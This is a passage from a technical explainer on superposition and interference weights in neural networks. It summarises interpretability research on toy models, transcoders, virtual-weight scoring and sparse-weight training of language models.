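| x′₁ | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| x′₂ | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| x′₃ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| x′₄ | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| x′₅ | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

The model has to copy each of five features to its own output, which takes five connections. The matrix has 25 non-zero entries, and the other 20 exist only because the features share two dimensions.

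If only the first feature is present, at full strength, ReLU removes the two readings of −0.81, and a negative bias can remove the readings of 0.31. Suppose we make every direction about 1.2 times as long, which multiplies the whole table by 1.45, and set each bias to −0.45. The first output is then 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, the neighbours' outputs are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two are still zero. The reconstruction is perfect, even though every entry in the matrix is non-zero.

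The output is less accurate for weaker features. At half strength, the first feature produces an output of 0.28 instead of 0.5. A more negative bias would reduce false readings but make these underestimates worse. Elhage and colleagues report that trained models use only a slightly negative bias.

Errors can be worse when two features are present at once. If the first and third are both fully present, each cancels most of the other and both outputs are zero, while the second feature, which is absent, gets a reading of 0.45. When each feature is present 5% of the time, about 10% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. When each is present 0.1% of the time, that share falls to about 0.2%.

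### From storage to computation

A network also has to compute new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the exact method takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When the features were rare, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. It used many of its neurons for several features each, and some for just one.

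Hänni, Mendel and colleagues proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) that such sharing can be very efficient. Their task is to compute, for every pair of m on-or-off features, whether both are on. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious method uses one neuron for each pair, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The method connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with input weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron is active when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both "French" and "legal text" shows whether both features are on. Other features can also activate some of these neurons, but the subsets differ, so few neurons are activated by mistake at the same time.

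If only a few features are ever on at once, the number of neurons this requires grows more slowly than any power of m. When the input features are themselves in superposition, one layer needs a width that grows roughly as √m. The outputs are noisy, and the error shrinks only as one over the square root of the width, so halving it takes four times as many neurons. Errors can also build up from layer to layer, so the deep version has extra layers that reduce the noise in the features, and its width grows roughly as m^(2/3).

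These proofs apply to very large problems. The simplest version requires a width of around (log m)⁸, ignoring constant factors, or about 5 million neurons for 1,000 features. The obvious method would need fewer, since there are only a tenth as many pairs of features. The proofs also assume that features are either on or off and that only a few are on at a time. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are that rare.

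The construction does show how a sparse design can produce dense weights. Each neuron is connected to only a small share of the features. But when the inputs are in superposition, the layer first has to read each feature from its direction, and Hänni and colleagues build this step into the input weights by multiplying two matrices. A feature's direction generally has some component along every channel, so the resulting weights connect each neuron to nearly every channel.

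In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit on how many features a layer can compute. Suppose a designer can choose any pair of 1,000 features for each output. Specifying one pair takes about 19 bits, and the weights must contain this information for every output. For a broad class of such tasks, m′ outputs therefore need on the order of m′ log m′ bits of weights. A layer with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, which is roughly 100,000 for 1,000 neurons, again ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that comes close to the limit.

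Merely storing features takes far fewer dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The amount of noise depends on how many features are present at once. According to *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), k features in random directions in d dimensions add noise of about √(k/d) to a reading. For 20 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is about 0.14.

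### Do trained networks compute this way?

People can design networks that compute in superposition, but gradient descent may not find them. One small network appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 features with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) found that the network probably did well because the set-up mistakenly mixed other inputs into the target outputs. Without that mixing, the network did no better than one that computes 50 of the ReLUs and ignores the rest.

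In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a version without the flaw. When they minimised the squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the other half. When they minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes much more heavily, it learned all 100 features about equally well. The best alternative without superposition had a fourth-power error about 26 times as high.

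Each feature had large weights to between five and seven neurons, and each neuron had large weights from 10 to 12 features. The large weights averaged 0.34. The other 89% of the input weights were small but not zero, averaging −0.02. The two groups were easy to tell apart because each input was one feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried giving the features random directions in a space of 1,000 channels, and training produced the same solution. In that case, each weight from a channel to a neuron combines the effects of many features, so the individual weights would no longer show the two groups.

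Training can also produce dense circuits where the proofs use sparse ones, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports for a network trained to combine every pair of features. Language models minimise neither the squared error nor its fourth power, so these small networks do not show how much a language model's neurons compute in superposition.

### Evidence from the neurons of language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for superposition in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. It used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from at most k neurons. The feature may have its own neuron if one is enough to detect it, or may be spread across several if more are needed.

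They tested 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose words mean something different on their own. For each term, they found individual neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the full term from other phrases containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons were active for many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words they observed. This closely resembles Hänni and colleagues' method, which averages ambiguous neurons to get an unambiguous result.

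Two-word phrases suit this arrangement because only one can end at any given word, so two are never present at once to interfere with each other. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers also tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as one would expect if they filter out interference the way the pentagon model does.

Other features did seem to have dedicated neurons, mostly in the middle layers. Setting one "French" neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, removing a single neuron of this kind raised the loss by only 0.2%.

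A feature spread over several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. A "living female footballer" feature might combine separate neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer", each with one clear meaning. Superposition also requires more features than neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues did not count the features. They argue that features must outnumber neurons, since GPT-3 has 5 million neurons and has probably learned of more people than that. This is plausible, but it assumes each person counts as a separate feature. Some researchers now argue that superposition does not explain polysemantic neurons at all.

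### Evidence from the residual stream

The case for superposition is stronger in the residual stream, which has few dimensions compared with the number of things the model has to distinguish. The last matrix of a language model has one direction for each token in its vocabulary. There are often more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so these directions can't all be perpendicular.

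In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) connected this crowding to scaling laws, the regular way loss falls as models get larger. They used a variant of the toy model in which some features are more common than others. When the model stored only the most common features, its loss depended on how often the ignored ones occurred. When it stored all of them with overlaps, its loss fell in proportion to 1/m across a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because the average squared overlap between many directions spread out in m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

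They then examined the last matrix in language models from four families, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights each. The squared overlaps between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. After they subtracted a constant for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, the rest fell as m to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1.

The overlaps alone are weak evidence about what training does, because random directions would also give 1/m. Wider models usually have more layers, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from the layers' computations shrinks at a similar rate. The result concerns how models store tokens, so it doesn't show that an MLP neuron computes several features at once.

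Researchers have also found evidence of more abstract features in the residual stream. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites work that used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions. But researchers choose in advance how many features a sparse autoencoder can have, and Hänni and colleagues doubt how strongly the success of sparse autoencoders supports the superposition hypothesis. They also proved that a wide enough layer of random weights makes every pair of on-off features readable, so a feature can be detectable even if the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

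### Why deleting small weights wouldn't help

Some dense matrices become sparse after the right rotation, but superposition causes density that no rotation can remove. In the pentagon model, W has two rows and five columns. With the first feature along the horizontal axis, the columns are (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). Nine of the ten weights are non-zero, and no rotation leaves fewer than nine, because no two of the five directions are perpendicular. To describe the model with one connection per feature, we need five directions in a space with only two dimensions.

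Magnitude pruning would start with the two weights of 0.31. Removing them eliminates the overlap between the first feature and its neighbours, but raises the overlap between the second and third features from 0.31 to 0.56. With the same scale and bias as before, the second feature at full strength produces an output of 0.86 instead of 1, and the third feature's output is 0.36 instead of 0. Retraining could adjust the remaining weights, but it couldn't remove the errors from the table, because five separate connections require a matrix of rank five, and any matrix that passes through two dimensions has a rank of at most two.

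If superposition is the main cause, a network's density is a result of compression. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) defines superposition as storing more than a layer can hold without interference. Small weights would then be like the low-order digits of a compressed file, where each digit affects many parts of the content. Adler and Shavit point out that their theorem also limits how much a network can be pruned without losing some of what it computes. Real networks may be far from this limit, which would explain why SparseGPT could remove half the weights of some large models, provided it adjusted the rest. The remaining weights were still shared between features, so the pruned models were no closer to having one connection per feature.

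Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy models by penalising hidden-layer activations, but the models then no longer represented the less important features and had a higher loss. A network would need more neurons, perhaps many times more, to keep all its features without overlap. Mixture-of-experts models may make the extra neurons practical, since they use only a few experts for each token. The alternative is to leave the network as it is, find its features, and work out which connections between them are interference weights (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*).

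## Can connections that do no useful work be found and removed?

Of the 25 connections between features in the pentagon model, five are useful for its task and 20 are interference weights. The two kinds are easy to tell apart because Elhage and colleagues chose the task. Nobody knows in advance which connections are useful in a language model, so researchers must infer this from the trained weights and the text the model processes.

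Suppose that a transcoder has found good features. When feature s is active, it adds its activation times a fixed vector dₛ to the residual stream. A later feature t measures the stream along another fixed vector, eₜ. The virtual weight from s to t is

Vₛₜ = dₛ · eₜ

which is the same channel-by-channel sum as for a pair of neurons. If s has an activation of 3 and the virtual weight is 0.5, s directly adds 1.5 to the input of t, whatever the text is about.

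A virtual weight is zero only if the two vectors are exactly perpendicular. Millions of features can't all be perpendicular in a few thousand channels, so nearly every pair has a non-zero virtual weight, even when each feature has a clear meaning. Training doesn't keep a virtual weight small if the two features never occur together. For example, if no text about French cooking contains a Python error message, even a very large weight between the French cooking feature and the Python error feature never changes a prediction. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model with two groups of 100 features that never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative.

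*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that overlap between features that often occur together can be useful, because each feature then strengthens the other's signal.

### Large weights that are never used

Anthropic ran into this problem with real models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of every MLP block from that layer on. Its virtual weight to a later feature is therefore a sum over the layers in between:

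Vₛₜ = Σₗ dₛ,ₗ · eₜ

One feature in the smaller model promoted the names of games. A few of its strongest connections made sense, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many had no clear link to games. The researchers then took 1,000 features and recorded which connected pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. This suggests interference, although some of those pairs might be active together in text outside the sample.

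To filter out unused connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

(E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]) × Vₛₜ

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two features and E is the average over a large sample of text. With this measure, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. But some tiny virtual weights also ranked near the top because their features were often active together, so the ranking depends heavily on the sample of text and not just on the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) makes the same objection. The measure also fails to detect inhibition, since a feature that always switches another one off is never active at the same time.

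The filtered weights contain some information about which features affect a model's answers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to represent "green". Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the other did nothing. Their filtered connections explained the difference, because the second feature mostly led to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. In a small test with ten groups of similar-looking features, Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick the one feature in each group that would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it averaged 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature. Adding the filtered connections improved this modestly, to 0.381.

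Another way to reduce interference is to study only the features that matter for a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" had connections to features that promote numbers ending in 5.

For most of their work, however, they gave up on general weights and explained one prompt at a time. They drew an attribution graph, in which a connection's strength is its virtual weight (plus any effect passed on by attention) times the activation of the first feature on that prompt. Inactive features have zero activation and drop out, which leaves on the order of a hundred features per token instead of millions. Further pruning can remove about 90% of the graph's units while explaining only 20% less of the behaviour. Olah and colleagues write that they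 took this approach mainly to avoid interference weights. The drawback is that each graph covers a single prompt, whereas the aim of reading weights was to find rules that hold for every text.

### Telling useful weights from interference

Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a model's virtual weights and the weights of the larger, uncompressed network it imitates. This definition is clear in a toy model, but nobody knows what the larger network would be for a language model. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Researchers can, in principle, test this in any model.

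Two toy models were trained from different random starts to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In this case, someone could find the useful weights by comparing the models.

In a second, more realistic toy model, each output depended on several of 128 input features, which the model had to compress into 16 dimensions. Some interference weights were as large as some useful ones, so no cut-off in size could separate them. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in a small language model, where a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, had useful and apparently useless weights of similar size.

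Testing every weight by its effect on the loss is accurate but takes a lot of computation. A transcoder with 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of virtual weights, and each test requires running the model on a lot of text. Olah and colleagues compared scores that take less computation, based on the size of the weights and on how the features are active together. These looked promising for keeping the most valuable weights, but less so for finding every useful one.

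A description that omits interference weights could leave out something important. These weights affect what the model computes on unusual inputs, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think it likely that researchers can mostly ignore interference weights when checking whether a model's goals are safe, but are not fully convinced.

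### Every connection in a tiny language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), applies the second definition to a transformer trained on English text and computer code. The model has one layer, 256 residual channels, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, for a total of 2.9 million weights. The researchers replaced the MLP neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features and worked out every virtual weight. The model has no normalisation step, so each one is a fixed product of matrices. In this table, "token" also includes the token's position in the text:

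| Virtual weights | Number (millions) |
|---|---|
| From the current token to the scores for the next token | 21 |
| From the current token to features | 21 |
| From features to the scores for the next token | 17 |
| From tokens to scores, through an attention head | 84 |
| From tokens to features, through an attention head | 84 |
| Between pairs of tokens, setting how much attention one pays to the other | 105 |

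There are about 331 million altogether, more than a hundred times as many as the stored weights.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Some such weights are hard to avoid because the output directions of all 4,096 tokens must fit in only 256 channels. Even if the directions were random, each would overlap with most of the others by around 0.06, and with the closest by more than 0.2. A weight that strongly raises the score of one token therefore also changes the scores of unrelated ones. The "utions" example is particularly convincing because both ends of the connection are tokens, so there is no doubt about what they mean and no need to rely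 on the transcoder.

### Effect on the output and effect on the loss

Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads to the score of one possible next token, it is approximately

½w² E[s²p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source, p is the probability that the model gives to that token, and E is again an average over text. A large weight can have little effect if it leads to a token that is very unlikely whenever the source is active. For example, take a weight of 2 that leads to a token with a probability of 0.0001, and a weight of 0.5 that leads to one with a probability of 0.3. With s = 1, their scores are 0.0002 and 0.026. The smaller weight is about 130 times as effective.

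A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a weight with negative helpfulness is harmful. In the example, removing the weight of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.37 if the token comes next and lowers it by 0.13 if another token does. The weight is helpful on average only if the token comes next more than about 25% of the time. Estimating helpfulness takes a lot of text because most weights help in some places and do harm in others. Estimating effectiveness requires much less, and the researchers computed it for all 331 million weights using about 537 million tokens.

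The "utions" weight was harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size put "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals.

The results were less clear for other features. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights were already sensible and helpful, so sorting by effectiveness made little difference. A feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to Arabic letters. Sorting by effectiveness moved these weights down the list, but some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

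Large weights can also mislead when another path through the network cancels their effect. For one feature that responds to line breaks in computer code, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text. But position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. Negative weights from spaces and similar tokens mattered more. Attention detects that the text is code, and these negative weights stop the feature from responding to ordinary spaces there.

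The researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. Weights with very low effectiveness had almost no influence on the loss. Weights in the middle of the range were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. So effectiveness works well for finding the most important connections, but not for separating useful weights from interference in the middle of the range.

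### How many connections can go?

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for random guessing.

| Virtual weights kept | Number (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 | 0.07 |

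Removing 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's perplexity by only about 1%, and removing 85% raised it by about 7%. Removing the smallest virtual weights first raised perplexity far more. This resembles classical pruning, except that removing a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any change in the stored weights, since each stored weight contributes to many virtual ones.

However, 15% of the virtual weights is still 50 million, about 17 times the number of weights stored in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the number stored, the model became much worse.

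They also estimated how many weights were helpful from a random sample of 7,765. About 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which would mean about 158 million in the whole model. Another 12.7% had no effect. The estimated sign of a tiny effect can be due to chance, but tens of percent of the sampled weights were helpful by a statistically significant margin. The remaining weights were harmful on average, but in total they did only about a thirteenth as much harm as the helpful ones did good.

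An estimated 2.43% of the virtual weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. At one per second, reading 8 million weights would take about three months, and reading 45 million would take nearly a year and a half. The 8 million figure is encouraging because it is less than three times the size of the original model, and these virtual weights might be much easier to interpret. But 2.43% of the sample is fewer than 200 weights. The calculation also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing millions together could have a very different effect.

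### A better basis or a better score?

Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is "still dense in this basis". They doubt that any other way of scoring the weights would do much better, because so many of them help at least slightly. They expect more progress from a different choice of units.

Suppose a model has learned that after any of 500 tokens that can end a word, any of 500 tokens that can start a word becomes more likely. This rule takes 250,000 weights if we describe it as direct connections between tokens. All of them are helpful, so a perfect test for interference would remove none. If we add a unit for "a word has just ended", the same rule takes 500 connections into the unit and 500 out of it, which is 249,000 fewer connections with nothing useful lost.

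Shorter descriptions probably exist. The model's 158 million helpful virtual weights can't all be separate things it has learned, because they all come from 2.9 million stored weights. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, the model can hold only about 10 million bits, far less than one bit for each helpful virtual weight. But people might not be able to understand a shorter description, since the stored weights are already a short description and people can't read them.

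The transcoder could also be part of the problem. Some of its features were polysemantic, and the researchers suspect that the attention heads were too. The transcoder didn't reproduce the MLP block exactly, so the researchers added its errors back without analysing them. The model had trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. With more training or better features, the proportion of helpful weights might be different.

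A model with many layers would be harder still, because its features would influence one another through chains of other features and attention heads, and researchers would need good units at every layer. Measuring helpfulness took a lot of computation even for this model, and Turner and colleagues write that neither of their scores would scale easily to the largest models.

### Training features to have few connections

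Ordinary transcoders and autoencoders learn features that are rarely active, but their training does not favour features with few connections. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) added this preference to the training in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They compare a reader's task to understanding a computer function, which is much easier when the function has five inputs than when it has 32,000.

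They trained one autoencoder on the input x of an MLP block and another on its output y, while minimising

‖x − x′‖² + ‖y − y′‖² + (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

Here x′ and y′ are the reconstructions, and the slope Jᵢⱼ measures how much output feature i changes for a small change in input feature j. These slopes together form the Jacobian. The third term penalises them in proportion to their size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion slopes for every token, but at most 1,024 can be non-zero because each autoencoder allows only k = 32 features to be active at once. Training the pair therefore took only about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

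On language models with 70 million to 410 million weights, the method greatly reduced the number of large slopes. With a suitable λ, the reconstructions were only slightly worse than those of ordinary autoencoders, and the features were about as easy to interpret. When Farnik and colleagues applied the method to models whose weights they had replaced with random ones, the slopes were much less sparse, which suggests that training gives models a structure with relatively few strong connections.

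A slope describes only small changes, so a connection with a slope near zero might still matter if a feature changed a lot. In practice this was rare. When the researchers lowered an input feature by 1, a large change given a typical activation of 2.5, the slope predicted the size of the effect for 97.7% of pairs. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88% had a straight-line relationship. However, the slope depends on which neurons are active, so the same two features could have a strong connection in one sentence and a weak one in another. The method therefore doesn't produce weights that hold for every text, and so far it covers only one MLP block at a time.

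Drori (2025), in *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tried to make the virtual weights sparse. The method learns a mask that keeps or removes each virtual weight while the transcoders and autoencoders are training, so two features are either always or never connected. A penalty encourages the mask to remove connections. Drori applied this to the 70-million-weight model and aimed for about 100 connections per feature.

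Many of the resulting features and connections were readable. One feature responded to capitalised words after "of", and another to biographies of notable people. But many features never became active, and the reconstructions were poor even when the mask removed nothing, because errors built up from layer to layer. Drori doubted that the connections were much more informative than the largest virtual weights of ordinary autoencoders, and expected an obvious improvement only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature. The method also needs a mask entry for every pair of features, which takes too much memory for a large model.

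Some features had many connections because the transcoders had divided a general concept into specific ones. A later feature that depended on animals in general might need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others, instead of one from an "animal" feature. Adding an "animal" feature would not fully solve this, because a model may use the general concept in one context and the specific one in another. If the "animal" and "elephant" features were both active whenever an elephant appeared, each would supply the part of the activation that elephants share with other animals, and the reconstruction would count that part twice.

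## Does training with almost all weights at zero make a network readable?

Farnik et al. and Drori searched trained dense networks for features with few connections. Gao et al. at OpenAI instead forced nearly all the weights to zero during training, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few residual channels. This makes it hard for a network to spread one concept over many channels or to use several neurons when one is enough.

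### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and they learned to predict Python code that other language models had written. After every step of AdamW, the training program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The networks started out fully dense, and the number of weights kept fell steadily over the first half of training. The sparsest models ended up with about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

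The optimizer kept computing updates for every weight, including those at zero, so a deleted connection could return if its next update made it large enough. Letting connections return probably helps, since Evci and colleagues found that networks trained with a fixed sparse pattern tend to get stuck.

The limit on non-zero weights applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, including the token embeddings, so it also fixed the stream's basis. Rotating the stream would fill these matrices with non-zero numbers and break the limit, so training favors networks in which single channels have a meaning.

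Gao and colleagues also limited activations, though only mildly, to one non-zero value in four wherever a block reads or writes. They deliberately left one part of the network dense, a table that adds a fixed score for each possible next token according to the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning, and the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs.

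### Isolating the part that does a task

To test whether the models were easier to read, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens in a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to the two differently.

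They then searched each model for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They counted individual neurons, attention channels, and reads and writes of residual channels as nodes, and the non-zero weights between them as edges. Each node had an adjustable value and stayed in the circuit only while that value was positive. They trained these values to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes kept. They held deleted nodes at their average activation over the training data rather than at zero, a method called mean ablation. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

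At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit's few nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact made performance on the task collapse.

Some of the 16-fold difference comes from measuring circuits by their number of edges. Ten channels feeding ten neurons have 100 edges in a dense network, whatever the network computes, and perhaps a dozen in a sparse one. A later replication avoided this problem by counting nodes, and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on most of its tasks.

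### A circuit that closes strings

Circuit size is only a stand-in for readability, so the researchers also spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The one that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A head in a later attention block uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the place where the string opened.
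3. The same head uses the other neuron's signal as its value. It copies a positive or a negative number to the last token, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The head's query appears to be the same everywhere, so the account treats it as a constant. When Gao and colleagues checked this on ordinary code, fixing the query raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 for removing it.

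This is close to the standard for reading weights described in Anthropic's note on interference weights. One residual node in this circuit kept its meaning on all the training data. Its value was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings, and near zero elsewhere. The researchers picked that node as a good example, and some of the others were less clean.

### A circuit that predicts its own mistakes

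Another task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. The head writes this average to a residual channel that represents the depth of nesting. If the average exceeds a threshold, a second head promotes the double bracket.

Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the detector gives 1 on an opening bracket and 0 on everything else. After 20 tokens, one bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. After 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, so a nested list looks flat. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment would make a flat list look nested.

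Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the full model, before pruning. The model closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and an unmatched bracket in a comment could make it close a flat list with two. This is much stronger evidence for the circuit than a low loss on the task, because the circuit predicted errors on inputs the researchers hadn't used to find it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may average in the same way, but they could also fail for a different reason.

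The drawing of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the researchers simplified it partly by hand. For example, two attention blocks wrote nearly the same signal to the depth channel, so the researchers removed one and scaled up the other. To test this, they replaced the extra signal with a multiple of the main one, which raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats. Setting the extra signal to zero instead raised the loss by 0.004 nats.

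A reader who started from the weights and didn't know the task would also see every other connection of the same components:

| Circuit | Main components | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 4 | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 |

For the bracket circuit, the table and the simplified account both leave out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the string circuit from the weights alone, but they think this would be difficult for the other two. So even with most of the weights at zero, the researchers needed a well-chosen task to see which connections mattered.

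### What the zeros cost

With the total size of the network fixed, fewer non-zero weights meant smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the network wider gave smaller circuits and better predictions, even when the number of non-zero weights stayed the same. With that number fixed, a wider network has fewer connections per neuron and more places to put them. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, recording which ones takes about 11 bits per non-zero weight, not counting their values. A sparse network can therefore store a good deal of information in its pattern of connections.

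Sparsity did not improve every measure of readability. Gao and colleagues tried replacing the values of each circuit's nodes with two levels, "on" and "off", since a node that works this way is easier to explain. The replacement tended to work better in models with more non-zero weights. Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units designed for such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Many neurons also stopped responding to anything during training, which wasted more computation.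 The researchers expect some improvement but think that networks with scattered zeros will never be as efficient as dense ones.

Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and more complex tasks would need larger circuits. In an online summary, they say it is unlikely that anyone will train frontier models with almost all weights at zero. They aim to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, from which researchers might learn what to look for in larger models.

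### Bringing sparsity to existing models

A sparse model could also serve as a translation of a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model and connected the two with "bridges", small maps that convert one model's activations into the other's before each attention and MLP block. The training objective rewarded accurate conversion. It also rewarded hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, for making the same predictions as the dense model.

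The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model. When they switched a channel for the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single", the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. Changing a channel for lines of code that should end in a colon had a similar but weaker effect. In these two cases, the sparse model's units corresponded to something in the dense model, but the results don't show that the dense model carries out the same steps. Because a sparse copy of an entire frontier model would cost too much, the researchers suggest training one only on a narrow set of important texts, such as those involving deception.

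*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a trained weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, without training a second model. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into simple paths, but each path usually involves every input and output. On models of up to 27 billion weights, with one matrix replaced at a time, the method needed fewer connections per task than transcoders equally faithful to the original, and less than 1% as much data. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the small GPT-2 at once also worked, after some further training of the non-zero values.

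Attention can be sparse without zeros in the weights. In an ordinary head, each token attends at least a little to every earlier token. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to each of these links in already trained models, then trained the models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

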